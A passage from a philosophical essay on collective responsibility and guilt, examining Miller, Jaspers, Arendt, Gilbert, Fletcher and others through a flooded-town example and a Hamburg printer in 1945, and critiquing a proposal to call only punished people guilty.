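In a defence of Young in Ethics in Progress' *Punishment in Question* (2026), Arif Guljar answers the complaint about vagueness. He argues that structural problems call for judgement and that nobody should expect a formula. He imagines a shopper who worries about exploited workers. She has little power alone but can do more through her trade union. She has gained from low prices, which gives her a reason to support the workers' campaigns, and she should follow their lead because they have most at stake. This gives her some guidance, although it would be hard to say when she had done enough.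 Guljar also turns the four considerations into a test for imposing penalties, in which "interest" means whether the affected communities want the penalty. This removes Beck's conflict, but only by changing whose interest counts.

### Miller and the flooded town

The British political philosopher David Miller separates the question of who produced an outcome, so that its gains or losses are properly theirs, from the question of who has a special responsibility to put a bad situation right. He calls the second kind remedial responsibility, and in *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007) he gives six grounds for assigning it. Suppose that the sea has flooded the town with the neglected dike, and that several other people and places have some connection with the flood.

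| Ground | Who has it here |
|---|---|
| Moral responsibility: they are to blame | The keepers who neglected the dike |
| Outcome responsibility: their free choices produced the harm, perhaps without fault | A farmer whose lawful drainage works weakened the bank |
| Causal responsibility: they merely caused it | The captain of a ship that hit the dike when its rudder failed |
| Benefit: they gained from it | A landowner whose fields stayed dry because the water went into the town |
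| Capacity: they are able to help | A neighbouring town with pumps |
| Community: they have ties to the victims | The victims' fellow citizens |

Only the first ground involves blame. Miller does not rank the grounds, so we have to weigh them in each case, and they may make different people responsible. Here the neighbouring town should probably start pumping at once, and the keepers should pay for the fuel later if they can.

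Guljar objects that Miller's approach looks backward and requires us to trace each person's contribution, which is impossible when millions of people are involved. That objection applies to outcome responsibility, but the last three grounds in the table do not require such tracing. A rich country that can help has one of these grounds for responsibility, however complicated the causes are.

Some philosophers base responsibility mostly on capacity. The Stanford entry cites Robert Goodin, who defends the American welfare state by arguing that collective action is the only realistic way, or by far the most effective way, to meet certain responsibilities. It adds that a community that cannot pursue all its projects must also decide which matter most. A town that has to choose between rebuilding its dike and reopening its hospital needs to know which matters more, as well as who is responsible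 for each.

### A crime in everyone's name

The political theorist Nenad Dimitrijevic asked what is left for decent people to do after a government has murdered in their name. In *Moral responsibility for collective crime*, which is about the former Yugoslavia, he defines a collective crime by three features: many members of a group commit it, they do so in the name of the whole group, and they choose their victims for belonging to another group. He also thinks it requires broad support, so he includes the crimes of Nazi Germany and of Serbia under Slobodan Milošević but not Stalin's, since in his view Stalin relied on fear and got obedience without much real agreement.

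Dimitrijevic argues that after a collective crime, every member of the group has a "duty to respond", including those who opposed the crime and those who could have done nothing about it. He insists that this duty is neither guilt nor blame. Members owe the response first to the victims, who are entitled to hear a clear public rejection of what the killers did in everyone's name. They also owe it to one another, because a society that learned to treat murder as a good deed has damaged its members' ability to tell right from wrong, and they have to restore that ability together if they want to live decently.

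He gives two arguments for including the innocent. The first is that the crime becomes part of each member's identity, because the killers used the nation's name and values as their reason for killing. Someone who had always detested the killers might reasonably deny that they could shape her identity. His second argument is better. The victims cannot see who opposed the crime, and it is not their job to find out. Drawing on the philosopher Linda Radzik, he says that survivors have a "reasonable fear" of people who share the killers' identity, and that a clear word from those people can reduce it. Speaking up is a small burden for someone who opposed the crime. This argument does not depend on any theory of national identity, and it explains why the duty lasts as long as the fear does.

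Dimitrijevic's position is related to the New Polis author's, but he describes his own as essentially backward-looking. He thinks the duty to confront the past would hold even if it did nothing for the future. If a survivor had only a week to live and nobody was ever going to repeat the crime, he would still say that she should have her answer, which is hard to justify on the blog's account.

### Could it fall on people with no connection?

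Suppose the people of the neighbouring town are conscientious and easily shamed, while those of the flooded town are neither. Telling the neighbours that they are responsible for the flood might be the quickest way to get the dike rebuilt. The sixth step of the blog's argument would then justify telling them so. Smart's theory has the same difficulty, since it would justify punishing an innocent boy if that would frighten the rest of the class into working.

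One reply is that such tricks don't work for long, because people resent being held responsible for things that have nothing to do with them. This is often true, but it would make the tricks wrong only if somebody found out. A defender of the blog can also point out that it is about collective failures, to which the group's own members contributed, and this excludes the neighbours. But that restriction comes from the definition of failure, not from the purpose of influencing people, so it needs a separate justification. The blog also extends responsibility to people born after the events, who contributed nothing to them.

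The best reply is to use connection to decide who is responsible and usefulness to decide whether to press them about it. We would then be justified in pressing a group to change if it had one of Miller's connections to the failure, pressing it was likely to help, and the burden was fair. People born later can meet the first condition because they live by norms and institutions that they inherited and will pass on. The neighbours meet it too, but only because they own pumps. We can honestly tell them that they are able to help and ought to, but not that they let the flood happen, and they could fairly ask why the people who did are not doing more.

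### What happens when people neglect it

Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, identified a weakness in any account that separates responsibility from guilt. If a woman has a responsibility to help change something and does nothing, then once the time for acting has passed, Nussbaum wrote, "she is guilty of not having shouldered her responsibility." Making responsibility forward-looking therefore seems only to postpone the blame.

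Barry and Ferracioli ask whether Young would disregard people's past failures to act, and they raise three objections to doing so. First, it would be inconsistent to say today that shoppers and companies have weighty reasons to act, and in twenty years that those who did nothing owe no more than anyone else. Second, it would be unfair, because a government that wasted its money on weapons could plead poverty and leave a more prudent country to pay for better working conditions. Third, people would have little incentive to act now. But if Young does count past failures against people, they say, her view comes much closer to the liability model.

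Guljar gives three replies to Nussbaum. People can act from a wish to build a better world, whereas guilt often makes them defensive. Publicity and political pressure can hold the powerful to account whether or not they feel guilty. Unions and campaigns can compel those who won't act voluntarily. All three replies concern what will motivate people. But Nussbaum's sentence is about what is true of a woman who has done nothing, and it would still be true if guilt were useless as a motive.

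His own proposal reintroduces fault. He recommends "transformative sanctions", penalties justified by their power to change an unjust structure and not by what anyone deserves. In his example of a company that pollutes a poor neighbourhood, one such sanction bars from office the executives who knowingly continued the harmful practices. If changing the structure were the only aim, it would not matter whether they had known, as long as removing them helped.

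It seems better to concede Nussbaum's point and limit what follows from it. Beck reaches a similar view through Hannah Arendt, on whom Young had relied. Arendt excused completely powerless people from responsibility for the world they live in, which implies that others can be blamed for refusing it. Blame for refusing is still different from blame for the original disaster. After the first flood, the townspeople are responsible for setting up a proper inspection of the dike, although most of them did nothing wrong. If the dike breaks again ten years later and they have barely tried to arrange one, many of them are now at fault, though not a woman who called three meetings that nobody attended. And because Young lets people choose where to spend their efforts, a man who spent those ten years trying to save the hospital may have a good excuse that a neighbour who did nothing for anyone lacks.

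People can therefore acquire this responsibility without being blamed, but ignoring it does bring blame. The token players' norm likewise survived only because they disapproved of whoever broke it.

### Is it only a duty under another name?

If calling the townspeople responsible means that they ought to arrange inspections, we could just say so. The word "responsible" would add only a hint of blame, which the New Polis author wants to avoid.

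According to the Stanford entry, an obligation usually requires a particular act, while a person with a forward-looking responsibility has to use her judgement about how to bring about a state of affairs. The difference matters most when the first attempt fails. If the water board does not answer a letter about a dike, someone whose duty was only to write the letter has done it, but someone responsible for the dike's safety has to try something else.

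Some people also have more of this kind of responsibility than others, as Miller's list shows, whereas everybody has the duty to help a stranger in danger. And a group can have it when no member has a matching duty. A single resident can't establish a norm and so has no duty to, but each resident has the smaller duty to join in, or to help get others to.

Forward-looking responsibility is still a kind of duty, and its defenders can admit this without weakening their position. The blog's third step raises a more awkward problem. It says that members who believe their group is responsible become more willing to change, but they may become more willing only because they hear an accusation. Young thought that accusations made people defensive, while Barry and Ferracioli thought that the accusations against Nike had worked. If Barry and Ferracioli were right about people in general, "You are responsible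 for the flood" would motivate the town more than "You ought to inspect your dike", because of the blame that the speaker claims to have left out.

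## Whether a whole group can be guilty

In the summer of 1945, unsigned posters appeared in German towns and villages with photographs from the Belsen concentration camp and the words "You are the guilty!" The philosopher Karl Jaspers, whom the Nazis had forced out of his post at Heidelberg in 1937, noticed that the posters horrified people but also made them rebel, because they wanted to know who was accusing them. That winter he lectured on the question of guilt.

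Suppose a printer in Hamburg voted against Hitler, hid a Jewish colleague until the Gestapo found the hiding place, and was imprisoned until 1945. On his way home he walks past one of the posters. Its accusation is plainly false of him. It is harder to say whether it is true of Germany and, if so, what that would mean for him.

### Jaspers's four kinds of guilt

In *The Question of German Guilt*, Jaspers (1947) thought that people were using the word "guilt" for four things, each with its own judge and consequences.

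| Kind of guilt | What it is for | Who judges | What follows | Can a whole people bear it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Provable breaches of clear laws | A court | Punishment | No |
| Political | What one's state has done | The victors | Reparations, loss of power and rights | Yes, all the state's citizens |
| Moral | One's own acts, including obeying orders | One's own conscience, with the help of close friends | Insight, penance and renewal | No |
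| Metaphysical | Surviving a crime that killed others, even if one could not have stopped it | God alone | Humility before God | No |

Jaspers held that only individuals commit crimes, though he allowed that joining a gang of conspirators may itself be a crime. Political guilt falls on every citizen, because "everybody is co-responsible for the way he is governed", so even the government's opponents must help to pay for the war. The victors decide how much, simply because they won, although Jaspers hoped that prudence and international law would restrain them.

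Jaspers himself often uses the word "liability" when he explains political guilt, and the German *Schuld* means debt as well as guilt. He does not mean that the printer did anything wrong.

Jaspers applied the idea of moral guilt to people who joined the Nazi Party to keep a job, professors who told themselves they were resisting from within, and officers who planned to get rid of the Nazis after winning the war for them. He accepted powerlessness as an excuse and thought nobody had a moral duty to die for nothing. But he held that even powerless people usually had some chance to shield somebody, and that those who were too afraid to take it were morally guilty. In his view, no court or foreign newspaper could identify them.

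Metaphysical guilt is the strangest of the four because it remains even when a person has done everything morality asks. Jaspers thought that human beings owe one another absolute solidarity, and that those who survive a crime while others die have fallen short of it. "We are guilty of being alive," he said in August 1945, of people who had not gone into the streets when their Jewish friends were led away. George Fletcher's *Liberals and Romantics at War* (2002) illustrates the idea with a case from the Talmud. Enemies surround a caravan and threaten to kill everyone unless the travellers hand over one of their number. The rabbis held that the travellers should die together rather than pick someone. If the enemies instead seize a traveller and the rest stand by and live, the survivors are metaphysically guilty, even though resisting would only have killed them all. The printer may feel something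 like this about his colleague, but nobody else is entitled to accuse him of it.

Jaspers had two reasons for refusing to convict a whole people of anything beyond political guilt. First, a people has no clear boundary, because language, culture, nationality and common fate each define a different group. "The Germans" describes a type that individuals resemble more or less closely, so we can't infer from it what any of them did. Second, people had said for centuries that "the Jews" were guilty of the Crucifixion, when a particular group of zealots had brought it about together with the Roman occupiers. To say that "the Germans" murdered the Jews would repeat the mistake. The second reason seems better, because a mob also has no clear boundary, yet we can still say that it burnt down a house.

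Towards the end of the book, Jaspers partly retracted this. He saw that readers could use his distinctions to escape all four charges. They could say that political guilt affected only their finances, that other people had committed the crimes, that their own lenient consciences cleared them of moral guilt, and that metaphysical guilt was a philosopher's crazy idea. Jaspers also came to think there was "a sort of collective moral guilt" in the German way of life, in habits of obedience and indifference to politics that had made the regime possible. He felt co-responsible for what other Germans had done, much as people feel concerned when a relative does wrong, though he admitted that this feeling was "rationally refutable".

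The remark about habits fits the rest of his scheme if we take it to mean that many people had the same fault. On that reading, it applies to the obedient but hardly to the printer. It also gives all Germans, including him, something to change. The feeling of co-responsibility is harder to fit in, and several later philosophers have tried to show that it makes sense.

### Arendt on guilt that everyone confesses

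Hannah Arendt, who had been Jaspers's student, agreed that citizens have to answer for what their state has done. She called this "political responsibility" and gave the example of Napoleon, who said on seizing power that he would assume responsibility for everything France had done since Saint Louis. She knew, as the introduction to *Arendt's Solidarity* recalls, that much of the German population had supported or tolerated Hitler's conquests, but she denied that this made every German guilty. Guilt, she wrote, "always singles out", and we can feel guilty for our fathers' sins only in a metaphorical sense.

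She also gave examples of how confessions by everybody protect the culprits. In a 1964 lecture, reprinted as *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (2023), she recalled that very few of the criminals showed any remorse while innocent Germans were declaring their guilt. When Germans debated whether to allow more time for prosecuting Nazi murderers, the justice minister objected that hunting for them would make everybody else complacent. Martin Buber opposed the execution of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, because he thought it might relieve the guilt of young Germans. Both men treated the supposed guilt of innocent people as a reason to go easier on murderers. Buber's argument fails if young Germans were not guilty, because they then had no guilt to relieve.

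Arendt saw the same evasion in a critic's reply to a playwright who had accused Pope Pius XII of keeping silent about the massacres of Jews. The critic said the real defendant was the whole human race. She thought people widen an accusation because they are afraid to name anyone, especially anyone in high office.

Arendt's claim that "where all are guilty, no one is" fails as logic, since everyone in a looting mob may be guilty, and the ringleader more so. But it is convincing as an observation about postwar Germany, because a word that applies equally to a camp guard and a schoolgirl doesn't distinguish them. Someone who speaks of collective guilt can answer this objection by saying who is guilty of what, and how much. Arendt's observation leaves open whether a group could be guilty as a group without every member sharing the guilt.

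### What Feinberg and Lewis leave open

Like Arendt, Joel Feinberg held that there can be vicarious responsibility but no vicarious guilt. A friend can take on a driver's liability by paying his speeding fine, but only the driver is guilty, because guilt consists in having done the wrong. For the same reason, the printer does not become guilty of Eichmann's crimes by sharing a country with him.

Feinberg's claim that guilt cannot be transferred from one person to another does not rule out group guilt. If a group did something wrong as a group, the guilt would be its own. Feinberg himself allowed that a trainload of passengers might be at fault even when no single passenger was.

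H. D. Lewis's attack on group responsibility has the same limit. Lewis thought it especially certain that nobody can be responsible, "in the properly ethical sense", for another person's conduct. If this principle led to insuperable difficulties, he would rather give up moral accountability altogether than go back to holding groups responsible. But the principle implies that groups are never guilty only if we add that all conduct is the conduct of individuals. The sceptics described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy base this premise on Weber's claim that groups cannot form intentions. David Cooper replied in 1968 that we do hold groups responsible in ordinary speech, and that anyone who objects has to treat these statements as mistakes, rhetoric or shorthand for statements about members. Defenders of group guilt still need to explain what it is for a group to do something.

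### What "we did it" means

Margaret Gilbert gives the most detailed account, which does not require a group to have a mind separate from its members' minds. In her example, Jim suggests to Jack that they set fire to a dry valley in California, and Jack agrees. By openly showing each other that they are ready, they create what she calls a joint commitment, which neither can cancel alone. Each can then rebuke the other for not doing his part, although neither ought to do it. They set the fire together if enough of them act on the commitment to bring it about.

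For Gilbert, a group is to blame if it did something horrible, was not forced to do it, and knew or should have known that it was horrible. We can't infer from this whether any particular member is to blame. One member, Jack, may have agreed only because another, Jim, would have beaten him, perhaps to death, if he had refused. In a larger group, the members may have authorised a leader, whom she calls Rex, to set their goals. Some may have voted against Rex. Others may have supported him before his personality changed for the worse, or may not know what he has ordered in their name.

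The account has an odd result in small groups. Suppose a third man has secretly threatened both Jack and Jim, so that each sets the fire out of fear. Gilbert says that a group believes something when its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body. If the two had confided in each other, the pair could have believed that it was acting under threat, and would have had an excuse. Because neither told the other, the pair has no such belief and so no excuse. The pair is therefore to blame although neither man is, and it is hard to see what it could deserve that neither man does.

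The case of Rex is more convincing. He at least is culpable, and he could do what he did only because the others were committed to following him. Gilbert thinks such commitments can arise even under heavy pressure, and in large populations whose members never meet. Perhaps enough Germans were committed to Hitler's leadership in this way that they could truthfully say "we did something horrible." The printer had made no such commitment, though he may have been party to a broader one as a citizen. Gilbert says protest does not necessarily remove a person from the group.

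Someone who is still one of "us" may feel what Gilbert calls membership guilt. This is pain over what the group has done, and it implies nothing about his own conduct. She uses this idea to defend Jaspers, whose feeling of co-responsibility need not have been irrational. She also urges great caution in punishing a guilty group, since the penalty will fall on blameless members too. It may be best to pursue the individuals whose own guilt is serious.

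### Fletcher's guilty nations

In lectures at Yale in November 2001, Fletcher contrasted liberals, who think only individuals can be guilty, with Romantics, who think the self extends to the nation. He thought Jaspers had acquitted nations too quickly.

Fletcher begins with an example from Philip Roth's novel *The Human Stain*. Coleman Silk, a professor at Athena College, refers to two students who never come to class as "spooks", not knowing that they are black, and the college drives him out. At his funeral a colleague, Herb Keble, confesses that he failed Silk and says that the college wronged him. Fletcher thinks Keble reasons badly. A better argument would not depend on anyone's feelings, but Keble feels guilty, infers that he is guilty, assumes that his colleagues have the same reason to feel guilty, and concludes that the college is guilty.

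1. The college acted as a group, because its members shunned Silk in the knowledge that they were doing it together. Somebody in the library who never heard of the affair makes no difference, just as a crowd can cheer although one spectator has his hands over his ears.
2. What the college did was wrong, since nobody gave Silk a fair chance to explain.
3. The college was negligent, since any member could have corrected the mistake by talking to him.

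This is a good argument, but according to its third step, each person who shunned Silk was at fault. The college's guilt may then be only the guilt of those people, who acted together and encouraged one another.

If an army commits an atrocity and the rest of the nation gives it varying degrees of support, we also have to explain why the guilt belongs to the nation and not only to the army. Fletcher answers that people sometimes experience the nation as an actor in history, as Americans did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Abraham Lincoln described the Civil War as suffering that both North and South owed for slavery. Jaspers complains that the German people has no clear boundary, but Fletcher replies that German law defines one easily enough. The constitution grants certain rights to "Germans", and ethnic Germans from the East may immigrate and become citizens at once.

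These examples show that people identify with nations and that a state can define who its people are, but not that all those people acted together. The German state is a much better candidate for guilt. It had procedures for making decisions, gave the orders and could have given different ones, so it meets the conditions philosophers usually set for a blameworthy group agent. We can call it guilty without deciding whether the printer was.

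Fletcher himself sees a serious danger in treating the nation as the guilty party. A nation includes its unborn members, so its guilt would seem to pass down the generations. He calls this a perversion of collective responsibility and compares it to the Christian doctrine of original sin. He also recalls Jaspers's warning about the charge against the Jews. He set out to answer that warning but ends up confirming much of it.

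### Should Eichmann have had a lighter sentence?

Fletcher wanted to use collective guilt to reduce the punishment of the guilty, though most people who fear the idea expect it to hurt the innocent. He starts from the case of Bogdan Stashinsky, a Soviet agent who assassinated people in West Germany on KGB orders. Stashinsky argued that the KGB was the principal and he was only its accessory. Germany's highest criminal court agreed, which reduced his sentence. Parliament later changed the law, so the argument would fail today. Perhaps the German nation had the same relation to Eichmann as the KGB had to Stashinsky.

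Fletcher rejects this version because the nation was not a separate party ordering Eichmann's crimes. He compares it to a jazz group, which expresses itself through its drummer without making him play. His second attempt starts from the idea that a person tempted to commit a crime can usually correct himself because the people around him condemn it. When teachers, clergy, politicians and laws all encourage hatred, they take away that chance to reconsider, and so they bear part of the guilt for the crimes that follow. Fletcher thinks courts should have considered this when sentencing Eichmann, the East German border guards who shot people fleeing to the West, and Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995.

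McVeigh is a poor example of someone excused by the climate of his society, since nearly everyone in America condemned what he did. Eichmann is not much better, because he helped to run the system whose climate is supposed to excuse him. The border guards are the best example, but even in their case the argument doesn't require the whole nation to be guilty. If a young guard had little chance to see that shooting was wrong, he is less culpable, whoever is to blame for that.

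The argument also assumes that there is a fixed amount of guilt, so that any guilt the nation bears reduces Eichmann's. On this view, if three hundred villagers stone a woman, each answers for a three-hundredth of her death. On the opposing view, the nation and Eichmann could both be fully guilty. Arendt would have given him little relief in any case. She quoted the novelist Mary McCarthy, who said that a man who orders you at gunpoint to kill your friend is only tempting you. Arendt thought the threat might be a legal excuse but not a moral justification.

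### Feeling guilty as one of "us"

People who blame a group usually want somebody to feel bad. Christopher Kutz, among others, thinks that only the group's members can, because a group cannot feel anything. Gilbert disagrees. If Jack says remorsefully, "We really shouldn't have done that," and Jim agrees in the same tone, the two may become jointly committed to feeling remorse as a body, which means that they should act and speak as a single remorseful person would. This explains how a state can apologise through its president, although the members are still the ones who hear the blame when somebody blames a group.

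Blomberg and Petersson (2024), in *Collective Blameworthiness and the Group's Perspective*, discuss a common objection to blaming groups. It relies on a view they trace to John Stuart Mill, that blame aims to make people feel guilty, and that feeling guilty is a mild punishment that involves admitting a fault. On this view, blaming a group unfairly punishes its blameless members and requires them to admit to a fault they don't have, which makes no sense.

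They answer that people can look at a situation either as "I" or as "we". In one of their examples, the parents in a small community could keep a good school going if enough of them paid a school tax, but far too few do. Each parent therefore pays for private lessons, which are worse than the school but better than nothing. No parent wrongs her children by doing this, because if she paid the tax, the school would still have too little money and she could no longer afford the lessons. Yet the parents together have failed their children, and a parent can recognize both facts.

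Blomberg and Petersson apply the same idea to guilt. In one case, Patrick is travelling to a match with other fans of his football club when they start to wreck the train carriage. He tells them to stop and tries to restrain one of them, but the others ignore him or hold him back. Blomberg and Petersson think it can be fitting for Patrick to feel guilty for what "we" did, even though he knows he did nothing wrong himself. In a second case, Agnetha, Björn and Benny all come to find their colleague Frida odd. Björn and Benny make fun of her, and Frida becomes severely depressed. Agnetha has always treated her with respect, but Blomberg and Petersson think that she should feel some guilt as one of the three, and that we could criticise her if she felt none. The feeling would lead her to apologise for the group and to press the other two to make amends, whereas a bystander would only disapprove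 of them.

Agnetha's case is persuasive partly because she is not wholly innocent. She shared the attitude that the others expressed, and her feeling of guilt may be a response to that. Patrick's is the purer case, and they concede that he may fittingly feel no guilt when he feels estranged from the other fans. So whether the feeling fits depends on his loyalties at the time, but whether he is guilty does not. They have shown that Patrick's feeling is intelligible and could do some good, but not that he is guilty of anything.

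Tracy Isaacs, in *Moral Responsibility in Collective Contexts* (2011), distinguishes personal, collective and membership guilt. Some groups can act intentionally, so they can be guilty in the same objective sense as a person. A feeling of guilt is a response to the belief that one is guilty, and it is unfounded if that belief is false. By that standard, Patrick would be mistaken to feel personally guilty about the carriage, though he may be right to believe that he belongs to a guilty group.

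Blomberg and Petersson add that the members must have been able to identify with the group when it failed. Sharing a train carriage makes this easier. For the huge population that is warming the climate, they think it may be better to speak of political responsibility than of moral guilt. Germany in 1945 had tens of millions of people who had gone through the war in very different ways, so it was probably more like that population than like the passengers in a carriage.

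### Gatta's answer to Arendt

The arguments so far mostly concern what it is fair to say about the accused. The political theorist Giunia Gatta (2024), in *There is a corpse in the room*, starts with the people they have wronged. Her title comes from James Baldwin, who compared the United States to a room with a murdered body under the table that nobody may mention, until the people in the room can no longer talk about anything. She sees political guilt as a situation in which victims, perpetrators, bystanders and those who have profited all argue about who owes what. For Jaspers, the victors decide on political guilt, but Gatta thinks the powerless can assert it too, as many Americans did after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis in 2020.

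Arendt feared that white liberals who confessed their guilt, like the Germans before them, would enjoy the feeling and do nothing. Gatta replies that the problem is the inaction, since guilt can also move people to act and give up privileges. She thinks the language of responsibility has its own danger, because it lets the powerful decide whether there is an injustice and what to do about it. Guilt comes as an accusation from somebody else, and it makes reparation a debt, whereas nobody can complain when people stop being generous.

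She gives an example from Arendt's own life. When the West German government awarded Arendt and her husband pensions as restitution, the couple called the money "gifts", though many survivors would have said they were owed it.

Gatta is right that this difference matters, but a debt does not require guilt. An heir may owe what his father borrowed, and a firm may owe compensation for an accident that was nobody's fault. Gatta says white Americans who still benefit from past discrimination are guilty unless they do what they can to make the system more just. Their guilt is therefore for their own failure to act now. Arendt could object to the politics of saying so, but hardly on the grounds that guilt has to be personal. She would have to reject Gatta's claim that benefiting should itself bring blame in proportion to the benefit. That claim seems unfair to a person who has only just learned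 where the benefit came from.

### What the printer deserves

The printer outside the poster is a useful test, because every writer here has to say something about him.

| | Could the German people be guilty of a wrong? | Is the printer personally guilty? | What he may still have to bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | No | No | Nothing properly moral |
| Arendt | No | No | Political responsibility as a citizen |
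| Jaspers | Only in "a sort of" moral sense | Not before any human judge | A share of reparations, and whatever lies between him and God |
| Gilbert | Yes, if they were jointly committed | No | Perhaps membership guilt |
| Fletcher | Yes | No | Belonging to a guilty nation |
| Blomberg and Petersson | Doubtful in so large a group | No | Guilt as one of "us", if he identifies with the others |
| Gatta | Yes, politically | Not if he does what he can | A part in the repair |

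None of these accounts finds the printer personally guilty, so some of the dispute over collective guilt is about the word "guilt". Jaspers says that citizens bear political guilt and Arendt says that they bear political responsibility, but both would have the printer pay the same taxes. Smiley accepts the critics' premise that groups cannot act and intend in the sense that a distinctly Kantian notion of moral responsibility demands, but argues that another notion suits groups better. She and Lewis could agree on every fact about wartime Germany and still disagree on whether to call it guilty.

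We can tell which disputes are substantive by asking what would change if one side were right. If Fletcher is right, Eichmann should have received a lighter sentence. If Gatta is right, survivors can demand payment as a debt and have a legitimate complaint when it stops. If Blomberg and Petersson are right and the printer identifies with other Germans, something is missing in him when he shrugs and says he did all he could, though Lewis would find nothing missing.

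The printer's granddaughter, born in 1970, pays taxes that help fund survivors' pensions. This requires only that she is a citizen of a state that is liable, and the Federal Republic, founded in 1949, took over the old state's debts. The state can also remain guilty, as a company remains guilty of fraud after its directors retire. But if the guilt belongs to the German people, she was born into it, and no one can say when her descendants will be free of it. Jaspers feared this when he compared the charge against the Germans with the ancient charge against the Jews, and it is a strong reason for putting the guilt on the state and on the individuals who did the wrong.

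## Whether only those who are punished should be called guilty

The New Polis paper *Some initial thoughts on collective failure, responsibility, and guilt* recommends using the word "guilty" only of people we actually punish. The printer who walked past the poster in 1945 had just come out of prison, and many of the people who put him there were never imprisoned. Taken as a definition, the recommendation would make him guilty and most of his persecutors not guilty. The author cannot have meant that, but the reasons given for the recommendation could also support a better version of it.

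### The case for the restriction

The author gives these reasons in a few sentences. In full, the argument has six steps.

1. When we name the guilty, people conclude that everyone else is off the hook.
2. When we have punished the guilty, or made them pay compensation, people conclude that the matter is closed.
3. Most people recoil from the suggestion that a whole group is guilty, and probably rightly.
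4. Many social problems continue until people who are guilty of nothing change what they do, and no sentence or payment puts an end to them.
5. So talk of guilt is a poor way to get a group to deal with such a problem.
6. So we should call only the people we actually punish "guilty", and call the group "responsible".

This argument is about what it is useful to say, and the author says that part of the reason for the restriction is "rhetorical and pragmatic". None of the steps depends on what anybody did. A divorce mediator may ask a couple to stop talking about fault, which can be good advice even if one of them was entirely at fault. In the same way, the first four steps could be true of a group in which every member was guilty.

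It is plausible that calling a few people guilty lets the rest off the hook. Dubler, in *Guilt*, calls guilt "a designator of exclusion" and remarks that guilt of this kind always belongs to the other guy. But calling everybody guilty would let nobody off, so this is an objection to short lists of the guilty, and calling only those who are punished guilty makes the list as short as it can be. That restriction helps only if people also hear, and believe, that the others are responsible.

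The author could answer that blaming a whole nation also lets the accusers off. Dubler describes how societies brand entire classes of people as guilty and use them to explain society's own troubles. A Frenchman who blamed "the Germans" for the deportations did not have to ask which of his neighbours had helped.

The second step is about punishment more than guilt. Once a keeper has served two years for neglecting the dike, the town may well stop thinking about the dike, even though nobody inspects it. He is still guilty after he leaves prison. When nobody has been able to punish an offender, the accusation can stay open for decades.

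Even if the first five steps are right, the sixth does not follow. They give us a reason not to call a whole group guilty when we want it to change, but no reason to reserve the word for people who are punished, rather than for those who deserve punishment or those who did wrong.

### Four people after the flood

Suppose the state prosecutes people over the neglected dike. A court sends Bram, one of the five keepers, to prison for two years. Carel, another keeper, flees abroad and dies there in old age. Dora, a clerk who kept honest inspection records, goes to prison because Carel forged her signature on false ones. The ministry then fines every household in the town, including Eva's, who had spent years writing to the water board about the dike.

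If the guilty are the people we punish, Carel is not guilty, while Dora and Eva are. This definition correctly counts Bram as guilty, but for the wrong reason. Judges sentence people because they have found them guilty. If being guilty just meant being punished, the judge would be punishing Bram because she was punishing him, and he would have been innocent between the verdict and the sentence.

The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* (Dillbary and Miceli, 2023) contrasts this with a remark attributed to Bismarck, that it is better for ten innocent men to suffer than for one guilty man to escape. The two views are opposed, but both make sense only if guilty people can escape punishment and innocent people can be punished. Neither would be possible if all the punished,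 and only the punished, were guilty.

The New Polis article may mean only that punishment is necessary for guilt, not that it is sufficient. Dora and Eva could then be innocent even though they were punished. But Bram and Dora are both in prison, so something other than punishment must distinguish them. The obvious difference is that he neglected the dike and she did her job. If we apply the same test to Carel, he is guilty too.

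Whatever the truth about guilt, the restriction has problems as a rule about what to say. The townspeople need to be able to say that Carel was guilty and got away with it, and Dora's friends can't campaign for her release without calling her innocent. The rule would also protect offenders whom a government has shielded from trial, as the United States shielded some Japanese scientists after 1945.

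The rule also leaves unclear who "we" are and what counts as punishing. In theory the state alone decides who is guilty, but Dubler thinks that in practice guilt is assigned "less by monopoly than by cartel", since people also assign it on cable news, in church and in seminars. If such public condemnation counts as punishment, calling someone guilty punishes him, and nobody could ever break the rule. If it does not, whether we may apply a moral word to someone depends on whether the police and courts manage to punish him.

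### Guilty "in a different sense"

The author does not keep to the rule that only those who are punished are guilty when discussing Japan's wartime atrocities. The author calls the people who committed them, ordered them or knowingly allowed them "clearly guilty in some sense", without asking whether a court ever sentenced them. The author adds that we might even consider all Japanese who were of a certain age at the time guilty, "though in a different sense". Nobody is going to imprison them all, but we may want them to feel guilty so that they behave differently in future.

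By contrast, the author finds it absurd to call most Japanese people alive today guilty, because they were children or not yet born. This is the right reason, but it concerns what these people did, not whether anyone has punished them. If punishment were the test, it would be enough that nobody has punished them, which was equally true of most Japanese adults in 1945.

### Mill on wrong and punishment

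The two senses might be the same if feeling guilty is itself a kind of punishment. John Stuart Mill gave the classic version of this idea in the fifth chapter of *Utilitarianism*. He thought we call an act wrong only if we mean that the person ought to be punished for it in some way, if not by law, then by other people's bad opinion, and if not by that, then by his own conscience. In this broad sense, a member of the wartime generation who lies awake over what she cheered for is being punished.

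Mill wrote about what people *ought* to suffer, which can differ from what they actually suffer. If we combined his broad idea of punishment with the New Polis article's "actually", a man with no conscience whose neighbours admired him would be guilty of nothing, however many people he had killed. If guilt depends on what people ought to suffer, Carel is guilty and Dora is not.

We still need to know what "ought" means here. The philosopher Jonathan Riley reads Mill as holding that an act is wrong if and only if it *deserves* punishment, for the kind of harm it does to others without their consent. Because Mill was a utilitarian, a reader might instead take him to mean that punishing the person would do good on the whole. Carel would then stop being guilty on his deathbed, when there was nothing left to gain by punishing him. Mill also allowed that there may be good reasons not to enforce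 a duty against someone, provided that the person could not fairly complain if we did.

This helps with Carel on his deathbed, but it leaves open why Dora could fairly complain about her sentence when Carel could not have complained about one. The reason must be that he neglected his work and forged her signature, while she did nothing wrong. So people deserve punishment because they have culpably done wrong, and Mill's link is a fairly reliable sign of guilt but does not explain what guilt is. Mill may not have intended more. *Bain's Theory of Moral Judgment and the Development of Mill's Utilitarianism* presents the passage as an observation of what people believe when they call an act wrong.

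Mill also distinguished between what we may compel a person to do and what we may only urge him to do. The distinction between guilt and responsibility in the New Polis article is similar, since it keeps penalties for the guilty and asks the rest of the group to adopt better norms, but it does not quite match Mill's. If the townspeople ignore the dike for ten years after the first flood, we can rightly reproach many of them, so their responsibility was something we could compel all along.

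### The Nuremberg rule

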